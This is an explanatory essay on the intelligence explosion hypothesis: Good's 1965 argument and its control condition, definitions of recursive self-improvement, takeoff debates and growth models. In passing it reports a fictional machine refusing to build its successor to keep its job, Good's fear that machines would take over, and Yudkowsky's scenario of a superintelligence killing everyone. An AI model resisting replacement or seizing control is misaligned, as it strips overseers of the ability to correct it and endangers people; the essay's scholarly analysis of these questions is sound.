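# The intelligence explosion hypothesis and the meanings of "singularity"

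## Good's 1965 argument and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating growth in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems that improve AI systems. The hypothesis is that once machines become good enough at designing machines, they will design better ones, which will design better ones still, and human abilities will soon fall far behind. The British mathematician and statistician I. J. Good named the idea and gave it its standard statement in 1965. It has since also come to be called "the singularity", as the philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity*.

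Good (1916–2009) had spent much of his career around computers by the time he wrote about thinking machines in 1965. He finished a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941 and in May of that year joined Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre. He worked there at first under Alan Turing, a founder of computer science. MacTutor's biography *Irving John Good* includes his recollection that they discussed machine intelligence and automatic chess. In 1943 he helped to specify the second version of Colossus, the first large-scale electronic digital computer. He became one of the main users of the Colossus machines and produced more than half of the theory for their use.

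The argument appears in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. Most of its nearly sixty pages concern memory, meaning and how groups of neurons might store them. Good discusses the intelligence explosion in a paragraph near the beginning and a couple of sentences in the conclusions. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (2026), the blogger jefftk went through the whole paper, having previously seen people cite only that one paragraph.

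### The argument in steps

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Roughly the same thing is now called superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans across nearly all cognitive domains. To meet Good's definition, a machine must far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. A machine that outdid every living mathematician but planned a project worse than a competent manager would not qualify.

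From there the passage runs as follows:

1. Suppose that somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine. By definition, it far outdoes the best humans at every kind of intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is one kind of intellectual work.
3. So the machine could design machines even better than itself.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow, "unquestionably" in Good's view, and leave human intelligence far behind.
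5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good describes what would follow if somebody built the first ultraintelligent machine, but the passage gives no reason to think anybody will. He argued for that separately and much more loosely. The physicist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but replied that if engineers could build one at all, they could "fairly probably" build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, a figure he gave no calculation for.

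Good also leaves several assumptions unstated, and much of the later debate is about them. For example, he assumes that "all intellectual activities" includes everything needed to design a working improvement to a machine, although design in practice also involves experiments and equipment.

Good also assumes that better design ability yields better designs. His definition directly implies that the machine's designs would be better than the designs people could produce. But the machine can design something better than itself only if a better machine is possible and its extra skill is enough to find one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and that a brain with too many neurons might have problems of organisation it could not overcome, much as a business can grow too large. He thought it "odds on" that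 no ceiling existed.

The argument also requires repetition, because one round of design produces only one better machine. For an explosion, that machine must design a better one in turn, and so on, without the gains becoming too small or the rounds taking too long. Good doesn't specify the size of a gain or the length of a round. In a note to the 1962 essay, he explained that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", but no speed can be derived from the steps above.

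A smaller gap in the argument is that a machine able to design its successor might not do so. Good had read a science fiction story in which a machine refused because it did not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment, until it had changed "out of all recognition".

In 1965 Good referred readers to three of his own earlier statements of the idea, the oldest from 1951. One is a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958, which IBM printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). In that version, once a machine is "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, its owners can put it to work designing a better one. This older version is closer to what people discuss today, because the process can start before any machine surpasses everybody at everything.

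### What quotations leave out

People who quote the famous passage often leave out its final condition. Both MacTutor and History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* end the sentence after the claim about the last invention, but the original goes on to require that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Leaving this out makes the claim seem unconditional. Good is partly to blame, because he also omitted the condition when he repeated the claim in his conclusions.

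The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reads Good's condition as an admission that people will not know how to control an ultraintelligent machine and will have to learn it from the machine. This makes the condition odd, because people's control would depend on the machine already being docile, and Good did not explain what would make it docile. He had said more bluntly at IBM that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings, but he offered no method for doing so.

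Good suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near some critical size. If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many excellent ones. He valued work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt.

The other usual omission is the paper's first sentence, in which Good claims that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He never quite argues for this claim. A few pages later he writes that such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and jefftk infers that Good feared humanity would otherwise destroy itself. Barrat connects the sentence to the Cold War and to Good's experience at Bletchley Park, where computing machines had helped to defeat a mortal threat. Both readings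 are plausible, though little in the text supports either.

Even in 1965, Good was unsure that an ultraintelligent machine would benefit humanity. He took an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested valuing the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", so the value might be hugely negative, and he raised the possibility that the human race would become redundant. By 1998 he had become more pessimistic. In a biographical note written for an award ceremony, he suspected that "survival" in the 1965 paper's opening sentence should now read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Good never read the note aloud, and Barrat obtained it from Good's assistant.

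### Good's sketch of the machine, and his forecasts

Good described the machine he expected in general terms, without giving a blueprint. Its central part would be a very large artificial neural network, a web of simple units loosely modelled on brain cells and joined by connections of varying strength. The network would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many units working at once, because the brain works that way. An ordinary computer and a large information store would handle routine operations alongside it. An instructor would teach the machine much like a child, through positive and negative reinforcement. Connections that had contributed to a success would have a small chance of growing stronger, and idle ones a small chance of growing weaker. The machine would also need to be very good with ordinary language, so that people could teach it quickly and it could later teach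 them.

Much of this has held up. The AI systems at the centre of today's debate are large neural networks that run on highly parallel chips, learn by changing the strengths of their connections, and work in ordinary language. Other parts were never adopted, such as the suggestion that artificial neurons might communicate through microscopic radio transmitters.

Good also underestimated how much people would invest in advance. He reckoned that simulating a whole human nervous system might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and he doubted that anyone would put up more than about £100 million without first seeing an ultraintelligent machine. AI developers have now announced investments of hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, without having seen one.

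His predicted dates were less accurate. In the IBM lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between the early 1970s and the late 1980s. In the 1962 essay he named 1978 as the year in which machines would be designing machines and transforming science. He was most cautious in the 1965 paper, where he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century, but none did.

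Good's missed prediction counts against his sense of how hard the first machine would be to build, and so against the claim that ultraintelligence would cost only twice as much as ordinary intelligence. In 1962 he had thought that the main difficulty was to reach the latent intelligence of a small lizard, after which a human baby would follow at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. The missed prediction does not undermine the explosion argument, because that argument contains no date and concerns what happens after such a machine exists.

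### Models, training and compute

Good pictured a machine as a single object that someone designs and then builds. Present-day AI consists of several parts, and readers need to know their names to understand what "improving the machine" now means. Most of the definitions below follow USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a plain-English guide for the United States Congress.

An AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most of the parameters are weights, which correspond to the connection strengths in Good's neural network. During training, developers expose the model to massive amounts of text, images or other data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters step by step to improve the model's outputs. A large language model, the kind behind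 most chatbots, learns in this way to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human involvement.

Running a model, or inference, means applying the finished numbers to new inputs. Training one of the most capable models takes an enormous amount of computation, but afterwards the developer has a file that it can copy and run many times at once. A company that has trained one excellent engineer cannot make ten thousand copies of that person. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 GovAI paper by Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and many co-authors, points out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that copies of a capable enough system could add the equivalent of millions.

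Compute is the amount of computation available for training models, running them and experimenting. A company that gives more compute to one of these has less for the others. It comes mostly from specialised chips, the best known being graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. Extra compute can also improve a model after training. Bengio and colleagues describe large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science from letting models generate intermediate steps before they answer.

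A benchmark is a standardised test for comparing models, such as a fixed set of programming problems with a scoring rule. Much of the evidence about AI progress consists of benchmark scores, but USCC warns that a high score does not always mean a model will perform well in real use, especially when the test is narrow, flawed or easy to game.

AI research is the work of making better AI systems. A researcher proposes a change to a model's structure, data or training procedure, writes the code, and tests it in an experiment, often on a small scale first. If the results hold up, the change goes into the next large training run. Other people work on the chips and on the software that gets the most out of them. This work is the modern counterpart of what Good called "the design of machines", and AI research automation means that AI systems do the designing, testing and building that people did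 before. An important change for Good's argument since 1965 is that a better model can run on the same chips as the old one, so a round of improvement can happen without new hardware.

The argument matters in late 2026 because AI systems already do a growing part of this research. In a GovAI paper, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with others, urge governments to prepare for years of AI progress arriving within months. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the prospect as speculation that benefits companies selling shares. Two confusions make the disagreement harder to judge. People use "singularity", a word that Good never used according to Barrat, to mean several different things, and they mistake AI that beats the best humans at particular tasks for AI that beats them at nearly everything.

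## What counts as recursive self-improvement

Good's argument requires repeated rounds of design, usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. People use the term in a strict sense and in a much looser one, and whether RSI has already begun depends largely on which they mean.

### A strict sense and an inclusive one

The strict sense goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described a "seed AI", an AI designed to understand and recursively improve itself. In his default scenario, a single seed AI turns itself into a superintelligence. In the plainest version of the idea, from LessWrong Wiki's *Seed AI*, the system keeps rewriting its own source code without human intervention.

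The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term far more broadly. It covers cases where humans still do almost all the work as well as cases where AI does all of it. The AI may improve its own files or build an entirely new system. The process counts even if it only speeds up progress by some multiple, or if the gains soon die out.

Ord's sense fits current AI better. The strict definition assumes that an AI's intelligence lies in its source code. Most of a large language model's ability lies in its parameters, and developers who want a much better model usually train a new one. So when an AI contributes an improvement, the system that benefits is normally a different one.

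Whether RSI already exists also depends on the definition. The German magazine Der Spiegel (2026) quotes the AI company Anthropic as writing that RSI systems do not exist yet, but that "they could arrive before most institutions are prepared". Ord lists minor examples going back to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks. Anthropic and Ord can both be right if Anthropic means something close to the strict sense.

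Ord's definition covers both a loop that adds one per cent to the pace of research and one that transforms the world, so you can learn little from the label alone about how much a case matters. Some writers go to the other extreme and require that the gains never diminish. On that definition, nobody could recognise a case of RSI until it had run for a very long time.

### What makes improvement recursive

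Improvement is recursive when it raises the capacity to make further improvements. A translation system retrained on better data will translate better, but it will be no better at improving translation systems.

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) illustrates the difference with money. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the $500. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If he instead holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, his holdings grow by 4% a year, and each year's growth makes the next year's larger.

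Yudkowsky tests the strength of such a loop by imagining that $10,000 drops out of the sky. The money makes no long-term difference to someone who buys $100 of bonds every year regardless, but it raises the future earnings of someone who invests half of any money he finds. The equivalent test for AI would be to give a laboratory next year's model today, without the knowledge that went into it, and measure how much the laboratory's research speeds up.

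Some cases are harder to classify. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a chip can run, and an optimising compiler also makes the resulting program faster. If you run an optimising compiler on its own code, you get a faster copy of it. If you then run that copy on the same code, you get another identical copy, because the first is faster but contains no new optimisations. The compiler has improved itself without recursion, and Yudkowsky likens it to the single bond.

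The answer changes a little if the compiler normally runs out of time before trying every optimisation, because a faster copy will then find a few more. This is a weak form of recursion. If the first pass yields a 20% speed-up and later gains scale with the compiler's speed, the total rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%.

A model whose parameters never change can still rewrite the software around it, such as its instructions, its tools and the program that makes it check its work. If the new tools help it to write better tools, the system as a whole is improving recursively, even though the model stays the same. Tools that only help it to book flights don't count. This case fits the wording of the strict definition surprisingly well, because the system rewrites its own code and people may take no part. The fixed parameters probably limit how far the system can improve.

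An AI might also find a faster algorithm that its developers use to train its successor. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and Ord's examples include a more efficient way to multiply them that researchers found with AI in 2022. Such a discovery counts as recursive self-improvement only if the savings help produce a successor that is better at AI research, since otherwise the gain happens only once.

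By Ord's definition, an engineer who uses a coding assistant to write training code for the next assistant is part of a recursive loop, even though the engineer may be doing nearly all of the thinking. Using the assistant to write a payroll program doesn't count. The loop could be weak or strong. Yudkowsky discussed a similar case in 2008, in reply to the claim that computing was already recursive because chip engineers used computers. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had been limited to ten-year-old machines, the next doubling of computing power would have taken perhaps 19 months instead of 18. When a reader objected that nobody could simulate modern chip designs on such machines, Yudkowsky allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technology might be a problem.

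For contrast, Yudkowsky imagined researchers who themselves run as software on the chips they design. A chip twice as fast would double the speed of all their work, so the next doubling would take nine months instead of eighteen. He did not think this realistic, but it shows how much the pace of improvement depends on whether the improved product does the research itself or is only a tool for the researchers. Coding assistants were once clearly tools, but they are moving closer to doing the research themselves as they take over more of the designing and testing.

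The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that a loop in which each factor encourages the next need not produce accelerating growth. Someone who uses "recursive" to mean such a loop still has to show that growth accelerates, and someone who uses it to mean accelerating growth has to show that a given AI scenario qualifies. Yudkowsky replied that he meant neither. He agreed that feeding a process back into itself does not always speed it up, and said that most AIs would not take off.

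### The self-sustaining threshold

Whether a loop keeps going depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before. Suppose an AI system helps make its successor 10% better at AI research, and this leads to further gains of 5%, 2.5%, and so on. Multiplying 1.10 by 1.05 by 1.025 and the rest gives about 1.21, so performance levels off about 21% above where it started, however many rounds the loop runs.

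If each gain is nine tenths of the last, the process still stops, but only after a total gain of about 165%. A loop can therefore be too weak to sustain itself and still make a large difference. If every round adds 10%, the process never stops, and capability doubles about every seven rounds. If each gain is larger than the last, growth is faster still. (Gains that shrink slowly enough can also add up without limit. An example is 10%, then a half of that, then a third, then a quarter. But the first doubling would take more than 600 rounds, so the exception has little practical importance.)

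Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) compares this threshold to the one in the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The number k is the average number of further splits each split causes. Fermi's team stacked layers of graphite and uranium, and he calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

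At a k of 0.9994, one split leads to an average of about 1,700 in total before the reaction dies out. At 1.0006, which the reactor reached, the reaction sustains itself. The neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes that Fermi let it run. Someone without Fermi's theory would have had no reason to expect the 57th layer to behave differently from the 56th.

Yudkowsky called the analogy with a nuclear chain reaction inexact. One fission is much like another, but nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice, so AI researchers have to find something new in every round. In a chain reaction, k is the average number of further fissions each fission causes, and the reaction grows when k is above one. Its counterpart in AI research could fall as the easy ideas run out, or rise as the researchers get better, so a process might cross the threshold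 and later drop back below it.

This seems to be roughly where Eurisko failed. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built this program around 1980 out of rules of thumb. Some of these rules proposed new rules and could also modify the rules that proposed them. Eurisko won a championship at a war game, with some help from Lenat in removing bad rules. It came close to the strict definition of RSI, but its changes to itself led to too few further changes, and Lenat could not get it going again.

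Crossing the threshold is also not enough to make growth accelerate. If each round of improvement adds 10% to capability and takes a year, capability grows by a steady 10% a year. That rate rises only if the percentage gains get larger or the rounds get shorter.

### Software, chips and factories

The length of a round depends on what the AI is improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three loops through which AI could improve AI.

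In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and other techniques that get more out of existing chips. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, although adjusting a finished model takes much less. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (AI chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (chipmaking machines). Factories then need many months to adopt the new technology and produce a stock of new chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine raw materials and build and run more chip factories, each of which takes years to build.

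Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can collect data on their own workflows. Chip research requires physical experiments and relies on specialists, mostly outside the AI companies, who pass their knowledge from master to apprentice. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

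The earlier loops would probably still be running when the later ones started. This gives three likely kinds of explosion, with Forethought's estimates for each:

| Kind of explosion | Work that AI takes over | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months | about 50% | about 12 orders of magnitude |
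| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Many months | about 75% | about 18 orders of magnitude |
| Full-stack | AI research, chip research and all labour in chip production | Years | about 90% | about 23 orders of magnitude, using energy captured on Earth |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and effective compute counts better software as if it were extra computation. Forethought calls the numbers very rough. The chances also leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict, so the overall likelihood of each explosion is lower.

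The chance of acceleration rises down the table partly because each kind of explosion includes the loops above it. Another reason is that if robots can build more robots and everything they need, as in the full-stack case, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots then makes output more than double. Scarce raw materials could weaken the effect, though Forethought notes that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

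So even if the software loop is too weak to cause an intelligence explosion, the two slower kinds could still happen. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, a full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later.

### Takeoff, superintelligence and automation

"Takeoff" is the usual word for the transition to superintelligence, and a "hard" or "fast" takeoff is a quick and sudden one. A hard takeoff is also called "foom", perhaps from the sound of something expanding all at once. In 2001 Yudkowsky contrasted a hard takeoff, lasting weeks or hours, with a slow one, lasting months or years. LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* likewise distinguishes hard and soft takeoffs only by speed.

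RSI is one way a takeoff might happen. The introductory site AISafety.info points out that a hard takeoff does not require it. Yudkowsky has come to think that humans may make large enough leaps through ordinary improvements to AI before RSI matters. RSI can also be slow, at least at first.

Recursive self-improvement is distinct from superintelligence, which is a level of ability. Human researchers might build a superintelligent system with little help from AI, and a self-improving system might stop well short of superintelligence. The two are easy to confuse because, in the 1965 version of Good's argument, the explosion starts from a machine that is already ultraintelligent.

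Automation is broader than recursive self-improvement. An AI that processes insurance claims replaces human labour without making AI any better. Even automating AI research may speed up progress only temporarily, because progress can slow again if each improvement in AI contributes too little to the next.

### One project or the whole economy

If a loop sustains itself, it could run inside one company or across the whole economy. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008, and the exchange later appeared as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both expected very fast change eventually, but Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it left everybody else behind, while Hanson expected a more gradual process with many participants.

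Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool. It picks a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this plan could work, then gave the closest real example he knew.

In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools take thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AI minds would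 be an exception.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop had been too weak, because a computer mouse speeds up some of an engineer's work without changing the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that improves AI changes the system that does the thinking. Hanson doubted that AI projects would build on their own successes any more than human tool-making teams do. He also thought that information leaks help a leading project's competitors catch up, and he credited such leaks with keeping the winners of the farming and industrial transitions from getting as far ahead as the winners of some earlier ones.

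Engelbart's failure is weak evidence against a takeoff by one AI project, since his tools did so little of the research. Yudkowsky's reply explains why AI could be different, but does not establish that its loop would be strong enough for such a takeoff. Whether one project could take off depends partly on which of Forethought's loops are needed. A company with enough chips could run the software loop largely on its own, and Forethought expects a software explosion to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. A full-stack explosion would need mines, factories and robots, and would probably involve many more firms and countries, which is closer to Hanson's picture.

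The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later argued for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first. That AI would already transform the world, and growth would be almost as fast as with the better version. Superintelligence would therefore arrive in a world where weaker AI had already sped up growth.

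*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Christiano made this view testable. He predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the recent rate, so even his "slow" takeoff would be fast. He also thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely and puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Yudkowsky doesn't expect such a four-year period. In his main scenario, the economy grows about 5% a year until a superintelligence suddenly kills everyone.

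## When a feedback loop grows without limit, and when it only grows fast

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how quickly one doubling will follow another, and a short equation shows what that depends on. Let A be some measure of AI capability, and suppose that the rate at which A grows depends on how large A already is:

rate of change of A = k × Aᵖ

The constant k sets the overall speed, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly capability feeds back into progress. When A doubles, progress becomes twice as fast if p is 1, about 1.4 times as fast if p is 0.5, and about 2.8 times as fast if p is 1.5. Economists have long used this equation for the growth of technology, and estimates of p for AI start from their work on how much harder it gets to find new ideas. Ord calls the exponent r, but other researchers use r for the returns to research.

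### One example with three exponents

Suppose capability doubles for the first time in 12 months. Each further doubling then takes 2 to the power (1 − p) times as long as the one before. With p = 0.5 that multiplier is about 1.41, so the doublings take 12, 17, 24 and 34 months, and keep getting longer. With p = 1 every doubling takes 12 months, which is exponential growth. With p = 1.5 the multiplier is about 0.71, so the doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months, and keep getting shorter.

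The last series has a finite sum of 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. Under this equation, infinitely many doublings therefore happen within 41 months. This is singular growth, and on a graph its curve climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line at that date, called a vertical asymptote.

| Exponent | Growth after 24 months | After 36 months | After 40 months | After 41 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
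| p = 0.5 | 3.3-fold | 5-fold | 5.7-fold | 5.8-fold |
| p = 1 | 4-fold | 8-fold | 10-fold | 11-fold |
| p = 1.5 | 5.8-fold | 68-fold | about 1,800-fold | no finite value |

After two years the curves are still fairly close together. The singular curve takes almost 40 months to grow a thousandfold, then just over five weeks to grow another thousandfold.

An exponent only slightly above 1 is enough to produce an asymptote, though it may be far in the future. In the same example, the asymptote is about 15 years away when p = 1.1 and about 145 years away when p = 1.01. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that the asymptote moves further into the future as p falls towards 1 and disappears only when p reaches 1.

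Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. People who use these equations think that something will interrupt the growth before the asymptote, but that the equation may still fit much of the growth up to that point. Human population growth is a precedent. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the population's growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size, which corresponds to a p of 2. The pattern held over an enormous range of sizes before population growth slowed.

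### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

With this equation, all growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord shows that this is a quirk of the formula. He replaces k × Aᵖ with an unspecified function, f(A), which gives the speed of progress at each level of capability, and asks how long capability would take to reach infinity.

The time for a small gain in A is the size of the gain divided by the speed at that level. Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the integral of 1/f(A). If the integral is finite, A reaches every level before some fixed date, and growth is singular. If the integral is infinite, there is no such date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. (The speed must also stay above zero all the way, or the climb stalls.)

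Now let the speed be proportional to A × log A. The logarithm grows without limit but very slowly, so this is only a little faster than the exponential case. If A starts at 2 and reaches 4 after a year, it will square itself every year:

2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, …

A's percentage growth rate keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential, which makes its growth super-exponential. But A is still finite at every date, because the doubling times shrink too slowly. The first five doublings take 12, 7, 5, 3.9 and 3.2 months, and the nth eventually takes about 17 months divided by n. Those times add up without limit, so infinitely many doublings can't fit into a finite period. The result is double-exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

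Ord suggests one way AI research could follow such a curve. Suppose there are A AI researchers, and each gets slightly more done when there are more colleagues to learn from, in proportion to log A. Their total output is then proportional to A × log A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred the same formula to ones with an asymptote.

The gap between exponential and singular growth is narrow, though. Moravec found that a logarithmic factor like this one gives a double exponential, and that squaring the factor brings the asymptote back. Multiplying by the logarithm of the logarithm instead of squaring gives a triple exponential, still without an asymptote, and further logarithms can follow. Ord concedes that a small effect, such as researchers duplicating one another's work, could easily push a process out of this gap. If only the equation mattered, growth within the gap would be a minor case.

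### How long each round takes

The equation also assumes that every improvement, however tiny, immediately speeds up the next one, but every real feedback loop has a delay. If you hold a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the howl gets louder in steps. Similarly, an AI company has to finish training a model before that model can help build its successor. Ord calls this delay the generation time, and accounting for it changes the conclusions a great deal.

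Take p = 2 and k = 1, start A at 1, and count time in years. The continuous equation reaches its asymptote after exactly one year. Now let the same improvement arrive in yearly rounds, so that each round adds A² to A. The values at the end of each year are

2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

This growth is double-exponential, which is extremely fast, but it has no asymptote. Only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The total is therefore finite at every date, however fast the gains grow from one round to the next. The same argument works when the rounds get shorter, as long as they never get shorter than some minimum.

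Singular growth therefore needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord's theorem states exactly when a loop of this kind has a singularity. Two conditions must hold:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- The improvements must add up to more than any limit.

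Both conditions are necessary because if one fails, either only finitely many rounds finish before any given date or the improvements never take A past some ceiling. Together they are sufficient because infinitely many rounds then finish by a fixed date, and A passes every level before that date.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Ord shows this with two loops. In the first, the rounds last 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2 to the power A. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after 25 months. Yet this loop has no singularity, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … years, is infinite.

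In the second loop the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds 1/n to A. These times have a finite sum of about 100.6 years, so this loop is singular, but its growth is slow for almost all of that time. The total gain is about 69 after 50 years and about 516 after a century. All the rest comes in the final seven months, when the rounds would have to be far shorter than any physical process allows. Knowing whether growth is singular therefore helps very little in judging how fast it is over any period that people care about.

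The theorem also explains why falling doubling times can mislead. A doubling time combines the length of a round with the size of its gain, so a one-second round that doubles A has the same doubling time as a two-second round that quadruples it. In the loop with yearly rounds above, the doubling time falls towards zero although the generation time stays at one year. Falling doubling times are enough for super-exponential growth, but singular growth requires the rounds to get shorter.

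### Solomonoff's computers that speed up their own design

In some feedback loops, each round might take less time than the last. The classic model comes from *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985). In Ord's simplified version, AI systems speed up the computers they run on, like the researchers Yudkowsky imagined running as software on their own chips. If the first doubling of computer speed takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, the one after that half a year, and so on. These times add up to 4 years, at which point computer speed in the model becomes infinite.

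In his own, more complicated version, Solomonoff assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years while humans do the research, and every two years once an equally large community of artificial computer scientists has joined them. He also assumed that people keep buying AI computers, which adds more researchers. He calculated that his equations reach infinity between 4.6 and 21.5 years after people start to build up that community in earnest, depending on how much they spend.

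He did not take this literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually mark the point where equations stop being valid, and he identified the weak assumption as computing continuing to get exponentially cheaper. He wrote that "infinity is a bit high", but thought the research community would very likely grow a hundredfold in about 11 years with a medium level of spending.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, examined how optimistic the assumptions must be for computing power to become infinite in a finite time. He first assumed that computers produce knowledge and that each new piece of knowledge multiplies their speed. This leads to infinite computing power in a finite time, but he thought the assumption "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. Under a weaker assumption, that the world's computing power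 is proportional to its knowledge, growth is only exponential. If computing power is instead proportional to the square of knowledge, because computers become both faster and more numerous, it again becomes infinite in a finite time.

If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, and rounds shorten to match, the rounds last 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into about 20 months. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the rounds last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity. Doubling computer speed with each generation is therefore more than the model requires for a singularity.

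The weakness of both models is that they leave out constraints on hardware progress. Ord points out that doubling computer speed has taken ever more researchers and capital, and that a new generation of chips takes time to produce however fast its designers think.

### Floors and ceilings

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that could help improve AI take anywhere from seconds, for redesigning the software around a finished model, to decades, for replacing the current technique for printing the finest chip patterns. The quickest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so he expects their gains to run out soon if the slower parts don't improve. AI systems might also make each successor quicker to train, but this speedup would probably reach a limit too.

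In the example with p = 1.5, if each round doubles A but no round can take less than 3 months, the first five doublings still take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months. Every later doubling also takes 3 months, so A doubles four times a year, which is 16-fold annual growth. At 41 months, where the original curve has its asymptote, A has grown only a little over a hundredfold.

The minimum also affects how long the growth lasts. Forethought very roughly estimated that a software explosion has room for 12 orders of magnitude of growth, or about 40 doublings. The curve would cover that range within 41 months without the minimum, but takes about eleven and a half years with it. A ceiling on A alone would hardly change the date. If capability could grow at most a millionfold, the singular curve would reach that ceiling only about a day before the asymptote.

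Still, 16-fold growth a year is very fast. It would fit four years of the initial pace into every year.

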